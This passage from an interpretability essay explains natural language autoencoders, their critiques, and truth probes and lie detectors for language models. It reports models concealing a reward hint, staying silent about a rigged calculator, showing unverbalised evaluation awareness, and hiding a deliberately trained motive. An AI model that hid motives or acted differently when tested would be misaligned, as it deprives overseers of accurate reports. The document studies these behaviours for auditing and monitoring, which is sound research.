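3. The verbaliser writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
4. A third model, the reconstructor, reads only the description. It is a copy of the target cut off after the layer that *h* came from. A learned linear map, plus a constant, turns its last activation into a guess, *ĥ*.
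5. Training makes small changes to the reconstructor that bring *ĥ* closer to *h*. It also rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to close guesses, which is a form of reinforcement learning.

Both parts of the training aim to minimise the reconstruction error, the average squared distance between the activation and the guess:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

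$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

In the imaginary model with two-dimensional activations, suppose "Paris is in France" is at (3, 1) and "Paris is in Japan" is at (1, 3). Their average is (2, 2), and each lies at a squared distance of 2 from it. If the reconstructor returns (2.5, 1.5) for the first and (1.5, 2.5) for the second, each reconstruction has a squared error of 0.5, so the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Anthropic's autoencoders reached fractions between 0.6 and 0.8.

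This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. At first, the verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They show snippets of text to Claude Opus 4.5, ask it what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text stops, and train both halves on its answers. This training alone is enough to explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's style close to these early descriptions. A description that sounds like a report of someone's thoughts therefore gets that style partly from Claude's guesses about a text.

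### Evidence from edited explanations and other methods

Researchers can edit an autoencoder's description and test whether the target's behaviour changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, with the line ending in "grab it". At the line break, the descriptions mentioned a plan to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the target's activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, the new lines stopped ending in "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

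Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the added vector might have made that word more likely whether or not the original activation encoded a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector did. The edit didn't insert any odd numbers, so it can't have worked by promoting particular words. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

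They also checked descriptions by methods that don't involve the autoencoder. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, so the researchers looked for faulty training data and found English prompts paired with answers in other languages. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance, and a separate technique that traces which internal features contribute to an output supported this.

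Evaluation awareness is harder to check, because nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 it never expressed suspicion. The rate was 4% on real coding sessions. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic.

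The autoencoders have also helped in audits. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditing agent with an autoencoder discovered the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the model's training data. Agents with other tools did so less than 3% of the time.

This success doesn't show that the motive was in the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had indirectly learned about the motive from the same documents. An auditor can use a correct answer whether it comes from the activations or the verbaliser, but researchers need a further control to establish what the target represented at a particular token. They could give the same verbaliser activations from a version of the target that never saw those documents. If it still mentioned the motive,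 the information would be coming from the verbaliser.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge most of the method's weaknesses. The descriptions often contain false claims about the text, and the rate of false claims stays roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The verbaliser could also infer things that the activation does not encode. The researchers expect that a language model given the full text would do well on all five of their quantitative tests. Better results on those tests therefore show that the descriptions become more informative, but not that they contain anything a reader would not learn from the text itself.

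They argue that an autoencoder is preferable to a direct question because the verbaliser receives one activation instead of the whole conversation, so it has less material from which to construct an answer. Nobody has asked it about tests or Russian, either, so it has no question to build a plausible answer around. This is an advantage over LIT, although the verbaliser may still have learned from Claude's early descriptions which answers are likely.

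### Identifying a state without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that reconstruction rewards descriptions for distinguishing one activation from others. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from such a description even if the description is wrong about what the activation does.

They give the example of an activation that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", which a verbaliser describes as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

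The same can happen with the two-dimensional model. One description of (3, 1) might be "a true statement about a city", and another "two place names that often appear together". If the reconstructor returns (2.5, 1.5) for both, the descriptions get the same score, even though they differ on what the model represents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that removing true ones hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones. This may not answer the objection because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the deleted claims were all about the text rather than the model's reasoning. Removing related false claims also hurt more than removing unrelated ones, as one would expect if closeness to the right topic raises the score.

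They accept that the steering experiments go further than reconstruction, but think the results support a weaker conclusion than the researchers drew. Changing "reward" to "penalty" altered the model's choice, so the activation had some causal connection to that choice. But the activation could have been a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs. The checks on evaluation awareness have a similar gap, because an activation that encoded how artificial a prompt looks would respond to realistic rewriting in the same way as a belief about being tested.

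A 2026 robustness study provides the most direct evidence for the objection. Researchers trained two autoencoders on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They started one from Claude's ordinary descriptions and the other from related but entirely false statements that they had told Claude to write. Both autoencoders then went through the same reinforcement learning, and another Claude model judged their claims against the text.

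| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims correct before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims correct after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end, the two reconstructed almost equally well, but one made about eleven times as many correct claims as the other. Reinforcement learning had also made the ordinary autoencoder less accurate.

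One likely reason is that even Claude's false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the researchers trained another autoencoder only on the closing paragraph of Claude's ordinary descriptions, which concerns the last token, it explained 0.67 of the variance. A few accurate words may therefore account for most of the variance explained. The false statements could also vary regularly with the text, so that the reconstructor could learn to use them as a code.

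Training does remove some errors, but a false statement can survive if it helps to distinguish one activation from another. In another run, the researchers ended each of Claude's descriptions with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbaliser learned to repeat the sentence, but it vanished within the first 100 of about 780 steps of reinforcement learning. The descriptions had a length limit, and a sentence that is the same in every description can't help to tell activations apart.

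Larger autoencoders may be more accurate. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. That autoencoder explained only 0.61 of the variance. The Qwen autoencoder scored higher on reconstruction but was much less accurate, which is evidence against using variance explained as a measure of truth. All these accuracy figures are for claims about the text. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about a model's reasoning, and Šekrst and Geld suggest treating the known error rate as a minimum.

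### Controls for a verbaliser

Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the two parts of a description separately, to show which claims the reconstruction score supports. Researchers would then test the claims about what the activation does by editing them one at a time. If changing "softening bad news" to "estimating social class" doesn't change the reconstruction, the score supports neither claim. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

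This proposal also weakens their argument that independent checks are missing for hidden objectives and strategic deception, where such checks matter most. Researchers can run the steering test on any model whose activations they can change, even if they don't know whether it has a hidden objective. They should write down the predicted behaviour before the test and include rival descriptions among the edits. For evaluation awareness, one edit could change "this is a test" to "this is a real user", and another could change only the description of the format. If both have the same effect, researchers can't distinguish a belief about testing from sensitivity to format.

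Other controls test what the verbaliser itself contributes. In a text-only baseline, an ordinary copy of the model would receive the text up to the same token and write a description in the same style. Only claims that the verbaliser gets right and the baseline misses would count as information from the activation. Researchers could also train several autoencoders from different starting descriptions. A claim that appears with only one set of starting descriptions probably comes from those descriptions. Agreement among the autoencoders would be weaker evidence, because they might share the same mistakes.

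Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trains a decoder to write example texts instead of explanations, rewarding it for texts whose activations point in the direction under study. Anyone can check an example by running it through the target model, which isn't possible with a description. On a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the examples matched new activations more closely than a search through existing texts or a natural language autoencoder did. The check confirms that a text produces the right activation, but a person still has to decide what the examples have in common. For example, five true sentences about European capitals might point to truth, Europe or capital cities.

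In December 2026 Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team was now focusing on safety work, including monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, so a wrong description could mislead investigators. When Anthropic announced the autoencoders, it said that its researchers try to corroborate findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. Šekrst and Geld think the standard should depend on how a description is used. When it only suggests where to look next, they consider a published error rate and separately labelled claims sufficient. They want a description to pass a steering test before an audit records it as a finding about the model.

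## Other properties that look like truth

Even when a decoder's answer comes entirely from the activations, it may reflect a different property from the one the researcher had in mind. This is especially hard to rule out for truth, because true sentences also tend to be more likely to appear as text than false ones, more widely believed and easier to confirm.

### An early truth classifier and the word "not"

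Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They wrote most of the sentences from tables. For example, they used hydrogen's row to write "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and took a value from another row to write the false version, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a small neural network on activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. It averaged 71% accuracy with one language model and 83% with another.

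Azaria and Mitchell argued that testing on a new topic forces the classifier to extract what the model believes. This does prevent the classifier from succeeding just by memorising which cities are in which countries. But nearly all the sentences were affirmative, so a classifier could do well on every topic by detecting whether a sentence joins two things that belong together, rather than whether it is true.

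Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* by adding "not". They trained the same kind of classifier at three layers of a larger model, LLaMA 30B.

| Training sentences | Test sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Six other topics, without negations | Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Six other topics, without negations | Negated scientific facts | 37–41% |
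| All seven topics, plus 550 negated sentences about companies | Negated scientific facts | 53–60% |

The score in the middle row is more informative than 50% would have been. A classifier that gave every negated sentence the same label as the original would score about 18%, and one that handled "not" correctly would score about 82%. The actual score suggests that adding "not" changed the label in fewer than half the cases.

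A later model of the activations explains how a truth probe can do worse than guessing. Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that truth affects an activation in two ways:

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The direction *t*_G separates true from false in both kinds of sentence, while *t*_P reverses when the sentence contains "not". Among affirmative sentences, the average true activation minus the average false one is 2(*t*_G + *t*_P). Among negated sentences it is 2(*t*_G − *t*_P). A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative sentences therefore points along *t*_G + *t*_P, and the gap it finds between true and false negated sentences is proportional to:

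$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If *t*_G has length 3 and *t*_P has length 4, this is 9 − 16 = −7, so the probe ranks false negated sentences above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences cancels *t*_P. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the same diagnosis, that affirmative sentences alone mix the two directions and adding negated ones separates them.

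The remedy works on recent models. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted *t*_G on affirmative and negated statements in Qwen3-32B and reports an AUC of 1.0 within each kind. On 200 new statements, the AUC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 across 15 versions of the model. A well-trained truth probe therefore no longer fails on negated statements, but negation was the easiest alternative to test.

### Searching for truth without labels

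A probe trained on labels learns to predict what the people who wrote the labels think. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by using no labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a sentence and its negation can't both be true:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write one version that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No".
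2. Run both versions through the model and save the activation at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This is meant to remove the effect of the answer word itself.
4. Train a linear probe that gives the "Yes" version a probability *p*⁺ and the "No" version a probability *p*⁻, choosing the weights that minimise the loss below over all *n* questions.

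$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left( \left[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right]^2 + \min(p_i^+, p_i^-)^2 \right)$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
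| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe's final answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. The loss doesn't determine whether a high value means "yes" or "no", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which makes 50% the lowest possible score.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looked like a way to find out what a model knows when its output is false. The argument for calling the decoded answers knowledge was that few features other than truth would be consistent across negations.

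### Why a consistent probe need not track truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) give a short proof in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy the loss perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let *h* be such a property, equal to 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. The proof uses a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*, whose output flips between the two versions of each question.

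- The first term is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0.
- The second term is min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0.
- The final answer is ½[*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))] = *h*.

The loss is zero, and the probe's answers report *h*, whatever *h* is. For example, let *h* be "the question mentions Paris".

| Question | Correct answer | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer |
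|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Is Tokyo in Japan? | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Is Paris in Japan? | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Is Tokyo in France? | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

This probe gets two of the four questions right, which is no better than guessing. A probe that tracked truth would get all four right, but its loss would also be zero, so minimizing the loss does not favor it over this one.

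The proof shows that bad solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. A linear probe can implement the Paris rule only if the activations encode a particular combination of the city and the answer word, which has to be tested by experiment.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that the method can fail even on simple sentences and their negations. When they applied it to LLaMA 30B, the loss was only 0.003 to 0.013, but accuracy was just 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers, the probe gave affirmative sentences average probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, and negated ones 0.04 and 0.01. The probe had learned to detect "not" there, which step 3 should have prevented.

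Farquhar and colleagues deliberately added other properties to the prompts. They first gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, positive and negative film reviews and ran the method from 50 random starting points. With ordinary prompts, the resulting probes classified the reviews well. When "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly.

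In a more realistic version, the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may instead have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer. A third experiment is less open to this objection. In it, Alice answered some example questions about the topics of short texts. Because she disliked capitalism, she always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company. She stated no opinion on the final text, yet almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer she would have given about companies. Two simpler methods that look for the main differences among the activations mostly gave the right answers in this experiment, though they had failed the first two tests.

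*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method assumes knowledge is the second most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, after the one that step 3 removes. This is sometimes true, which would explain the good results on ordinary prompts.

Adding more laws of probability to the loss would exclude some properties but not isolate truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probabilities of a sentence being "true and commonly believed" and being "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1. A fictional character's opinions can also be perfectly consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent many such points of view, since predicting internet text often requires predicting what different people would say.

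### Pairs of sentences that separate truth from its neighbours

A probe trained with labels could also learn a property other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven such properties, including "true and commonly believed" and "believed by person X". For each one, researchers need sentences on which that property and truth predict different scores. The following pairs cover four of the main properties.

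| Rival property | First sentence | Second sentence | Higher score if the probe tracks truth | Higher score if it tracks the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely text | Paris is not in Japan | Paris is not in France | first | second |
| Commonly believed | Goldfish can remember things for months | Goldfish forget everything within seconds | first | second |
| True and easily checked | Napoleon sneezed before he was ten | Napoleon was born in Corsica | neither | second |
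| Endorsed by a speaker, after "Alice is sure that the Sun orbits the Earth" | The Earth orbits the Sun | The Sun orbits the Earth | first | second |

The third pair is different because both sentences are true. Nobody recorded Napoleon's sneezes, but he surely sneezed, so a truth probe should accept both.

These pairs work only if the model has the relevant knowledge. If a model has learned the myth about goldfish, a probe that correctly reads its view will score the second sentence higher. Researchers therefore need to check the model's ordinary answers first and leave out the questions it gets wrong.

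### Ruling out likely text

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made the first of these tests systematic. They wrote simple, uncontroversial sentences on several subjects, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", along with negated or reversed versions. For the plain city sentences, the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the text had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth. For the negated ones the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that tracked probability would therefore do well on the plain sentences and badly on the negated ones.

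They also trained probes on text with no factual content, in which the last token was either the most likely continuation or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on factual sentences where truth and likelihood go together, and worse than chance where the two conflict. Truth probes did much better. In the two larger models tested, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers labelled more than 95% of Spanish–English translations correctly. Neither likelihood nor anything specific to numbers or cities can explain these results.

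In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for plain city sentences was opposite to the direction for negated ones. In later layers the two were perpendicular, and in the last layers examined they pointed the same way. Bürger's formula offers a way to interpret this sequence. The two directions are *t*_G + *t*_P and *t*_G − *t*_P, which are opposite when *t*_G is zero, perpendicular when *t*_G and *t*_P have the same length, and identical when *t*_P is zero. On this reading, the model first represents something like "these two things belong together" and only later whether the whole sentence is true.

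When they steered the model along a truth direction, it often treated false translations as true. Steering along the direction learned from likely and unlikely text also worked, with 70% of the full effect in the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 85% for the best truth direction. This may be because truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 on the translations they used. That correlation also means this steering experiment can't separate the two properties as well as the classification tests do.

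Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their sentences can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". A true sentence about where Paris is, for example, is also commonly believed and easy to verify.

### Sentences in context

A probe might respond to whether a sentence agrees with the sentences before it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested probes on statements that followed a premise. For example, the model reads that a picture shows four children playing in water, and then that the children are wet. It has no access to the picture, so only the premise can make the second statement true.

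A probe should respond to relevant premises and ignore irrelevant ones. Schouten and colleagues measured this by dividing the average shift in the probe's output after an irrelevant premise by the shift after a relevant one. A ratio of 0 is ideal, and 1 means that the two have equally large effects. On school science questions in Llama 2 7B, a probe trained on statements without premises gave an average probability of 0.78 to answers that the premises supported and 0.24 to answers they contradicted. Those responses are sensible, but the ratio was 0.90 when the irrelevant premises were unrelated sentences and 1.04 when they were strings of random characters. Training on statements with premises lowered these ratios to 0.58 and 0.52.

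A reader who trusts a premise should raise the probability of whatever it supports, so a probe that responds to relevant premises may be reading a reasonable judgement. It could also be reading whether the statement fits the text so far, and a false statement can fit when the text is wrong. Random characters give no reason to change the probability, so the probe's response to them shows that its output depends on something other than the statement's truth.

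Conversation partners can have a similar effect. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers and kept it fixed while the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score moved with the answer the model kept. A belief probe's score should move if the user persuaded the model, but not if the model was merely being agreeable. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Fictional and invented facts

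Most truth probes are trained only on true and false sentences, so their training doesn't determine how they classify sentences that are neither. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore developed a probe with a separate class for such sentences. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, applied this probe to sixteen models, using two kinds of sentence without a real-world truth value. Some came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used names the researchers intended to be new to the models, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

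The probe was first trained to accept only true sentences, then retrained with one group of the other sentences relabelled as true. The measure was how many genuinely true test sentences the retrained probe no longer accepted. As a control, the same procedure was repeated with random vectors that resembled activations but came from no sentence.

| Relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
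|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Fiction | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Random vectors | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

These losses measure how far the probe's boundary moved when only the labels changed. Dies and colleagues call them retractions of the model's beliefs, but the models and their activations were the same in both trainings. The losses are still useful evidence about identity. The boundary moved most for invented words, which suggests that the activations for "Dostab is a scencer" lie close to those for real definitions and that the probe partly depends on how its makers label such cases. For cities, the invented names caused little more loss than random vectors did.

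The researchers also asked the models directly, after giving them 100 sentences of one kind to treat as true. With invented cities, the models stopped calling 36.3% of the true test sentences true, compared with 26.1% with fictional cities. The researchers did not test a list of 100 ordinary sentences, so the length of the list may account for some of the change in the models' answers.

### Models that play a role

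Role-play is the strictest everyday test of the fourth rival, endorsement by a speaker, because the model itself is the speaker. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical people and five typical figures from past periods. The main comparison was between sentences false today that the character would have accepted and equally false sentences on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. A probe that tracks present-day truth should treat both kinds alike, while a probe that tracks what the character would say should accept only the first.

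The researchers trained probes on Marks and Tegmark's sentences and rescaled the scores so that false sentences averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also had the model assert each false claim, then challenged it, and separately asked it a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
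|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A longer procedure designed to instil a character | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful data that causes broad misbehaviour | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first row suggests that a model can play Darwin fluently while representing the facts much as it did before. After the same training, the model defended 65% of the true claims that Darwin would have accepted. Prompting alone also made the model adopt the role completely but changed the probe's scores little. These results count against the idea that this probe simply tracks the speaker's views.

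The comparison with the third row is weaker than it looks because that row's figures come from different sentences. Its probe score comes mostly from denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while its other two figures cover thirteen kinds of claim. The absolute scores also raise doubt. The period beliefs averaged 0.43 after the in-character training, which implies a score of about 0.38 before it, so an ordinary model playing no character already placed these falsehoods more than a third of the way from false to true. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to plausibility or coherence, and aether theory is much more plausible than "The city of Denver is in Vietnam".

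Some evidence suggests that the score means more than that. Claims with higher scores were more likely to survive a challenge. The survival rate was about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average score and 27% for claims one standard deviation above it. The relationship also held for the change in score caused by training, so it doesn't come only from some claims being more plausible to begin with. But the correlation was only 0.21.

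Many other probes do worse under role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character such as a conspiracy theorist. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instruction to play a character. To rule this out, the researchers also placed both answers after that instruction, and many of the probes failed.

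To find out what the probes were detecting, they built three sets in which truth conflicts with one other property:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, which makes a false answer the likelier continuation.
- **The character's belief.** The instructions say that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13, but not that she will say so.
- **Compliance.** The instructions ask for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and an incorrect one as "[11]", so only the false answer follows the instructions.

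Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Compliance is a useful addition to the list of alternative explanations, because researchers often collect lies by instructing a model to lie.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple linear probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. It passed all three tests and had the best overall results on the role-play answers. This shows that the activations contain a direction that the three rivals can't explain. The result is weaker evidence that the probe would pass a fourth test, because the researchers designed the probe after seeing how the others failed.

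The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because they used different probes and sentences. Sturgeon and colleagues used a probe trained on plain factual sentences, while several of von Klinski and colleagues' eight probes were trained on data in which the instructions reveal the label. Sturgeon and colleagues also mostly presented their sentences as the user's words, while von Klinski and colleagues used answers that the models had produced themselves.

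### What a transfer test can exclude

Disease-detecting dogs performed worse when the dipsticks no longer gave them a cue, and the cause of the drop was easy to identify. A truth probe's failure on a transfer test is similarly informative. Success is harder to interpret because it rules out only the alternative explanations under which the probe would have failed.

Even for those rivals, passing the test may only show that truth influences the score more than the rival does. Suppose a probe's score is *T* + 0.5*L*, where *T* is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and *L* measures how likely the text is. "Paris is not in Japan", with *L* = −1, scores 0.5, and "Paris is not in France", with *L* = 1, scores −0.5, so the probe passes the test. But "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" is a false sentence that people repeat constantly. If its *L* is 3, it scores 0.5 and the probe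 labels it true. Researchers can look for such mixtures by including extreme cases and by checking whether the score varies with likelihood among sentences that are all true.

No finite set of test sentences can rule out every rival to truth. For any such set, there is a property that agrees with truth on all of its sentences and with popular opinion on everything else. Most properties built this way are too contrived to take seriously, but researchers can't rule out some natural rivals either. To separate truth from "accepted by experts", they would need a true sentence that experts reject, and they would have no reliable way to label it. Old scientific errors don't help much, because today's experts reject them too. Levinstein and Herrmann observe that training sets can't rule out every rival without including sentences that people can't label correctly.

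The difficulty matters most for questions that people can't yet answer, where a truth probe would be most valuable. Researchers could partly get around it by recording a probe's scores for disputed claims on a frozen model and comparing them with the answers once they are known. If the probe was more accurate than expert opinion at the time, that opinion could not explain its success. A poor result would be ambiguous, because the model may never have had the answers.

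The choice of tests should depend on how the probe will be used. A probe that checks facts needs to distinguish truth from popular belief, and one that monitors an assistant needs to work when the assistant is playing a role or following an unusual instruction. A monitoring probe also needs to be tested on the kinds of lies it will encounter, since the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested caught prompted lies much better than lies learned in training.

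## Whether the model uses what is decoded

A probe can pass every transfer test and still detect information the model does not use, because activations preserve nearly all of the text, including much that has no bearing on the answer. Similarly, a botanist can tell a tree's age by counting its rings, even though nothing in the tree uses that count.

### The argument from unused information

One could conclude that information a model never uses is not information the model has. The argument runs:

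1. A system has a piece of information only if one of its internal states carries the information and affects what the system does because it carries it.
2. If no later computation depends on the information in an activation, the activation does not affect the model's behaviour in this way.
3. The model therefore lacks the information, however well a probe decodes it.

The first premise resembles the definition of representation that *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) adopts from neuroscience. The words "because it carries it" exclude cases like the imaginary city model that adds its two numbers, where the activation affects every answer but the difference between the numbers, which encodes truth, affects none.

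The premise is too strict. A person can know an old phone number and never dial it again, because they could still use it if they had to. The premise is more plausible if it requires only that the information would affect behaviour in some suitable situation. This version still excludes tree rings, but it makes the conclusion much harder to reach. One well-controlled experiment can show that a model uses the information, but a researcher who finds no effect has tested only one layer and a few kinds of prompt, and the model may use the information elsewhere.

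### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists also train linear classifiers on brain scans, and many infer what a brain area represents from what they can decode there. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and reject it. Its supporters argue that a neuron can plausibly compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so a linear classifier is a reasonable stand-in for how the brain decodes its own signals.

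Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does. In one study, classifiers decoded the direction of visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5/MT+, the area that specialises in motion. A failure to decode can also mislead. In macaques, researchers could not decode which face the animal was seeing from scans of some face-sensitive areas, but they could from recordings of single neurons there.

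A link between decoded information and behaviour is some evidence that the information is used. When people judged shapes, researchers could decode the shape's category from two visual areas, but decoding succeeded on correct trials and failed on incorrect ones in only one of them. That area is therefore the better candidate for guiding the judgement. Ritchie and colleagues still consider such evidence insufficient, because the information in one area can simply correlate with information the brain uses elsewhere.

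Part of this criticism doesn't apply to language models. A brain scan averages over blocks of tissue larger than the columns of neurons that encode, for example, the angle of a line, so a classifier may be exploiting side effects of the measurement. Researchers can read a model's activations exactly, though a probe can still use differences that the model ignores. More importantly, they can change one activation and rerun the rest of the model to see the effect, which neuroscientists can seldom do with a person.

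### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) uses such interventions to turn three philosophical conditions on representation (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) into tests. Suppose a model has read "The man with the children" and must choose between "is" and "are", and we want to test whether its activation represents the subject as singular.

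The information criterion requires only a probe. If a probe trained on other sentences can tell singular subjects from plural ones, the activations carry information about grammatical number.

To test whether the model uses information about grammatical number, the researcher changes the activation so that probes predict number with less certainty, while probes for other properties, such as tense, give nearly the same output. Suppose the model gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% before the change. If it was using the information, the two should move towards 50% each. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its prediction is worse, but the verb still agrees with its subject. The change has disturbed tense, so the result is no evidence about whether the model uses number. Harding therefore requires the output to degrade "in an expected way".

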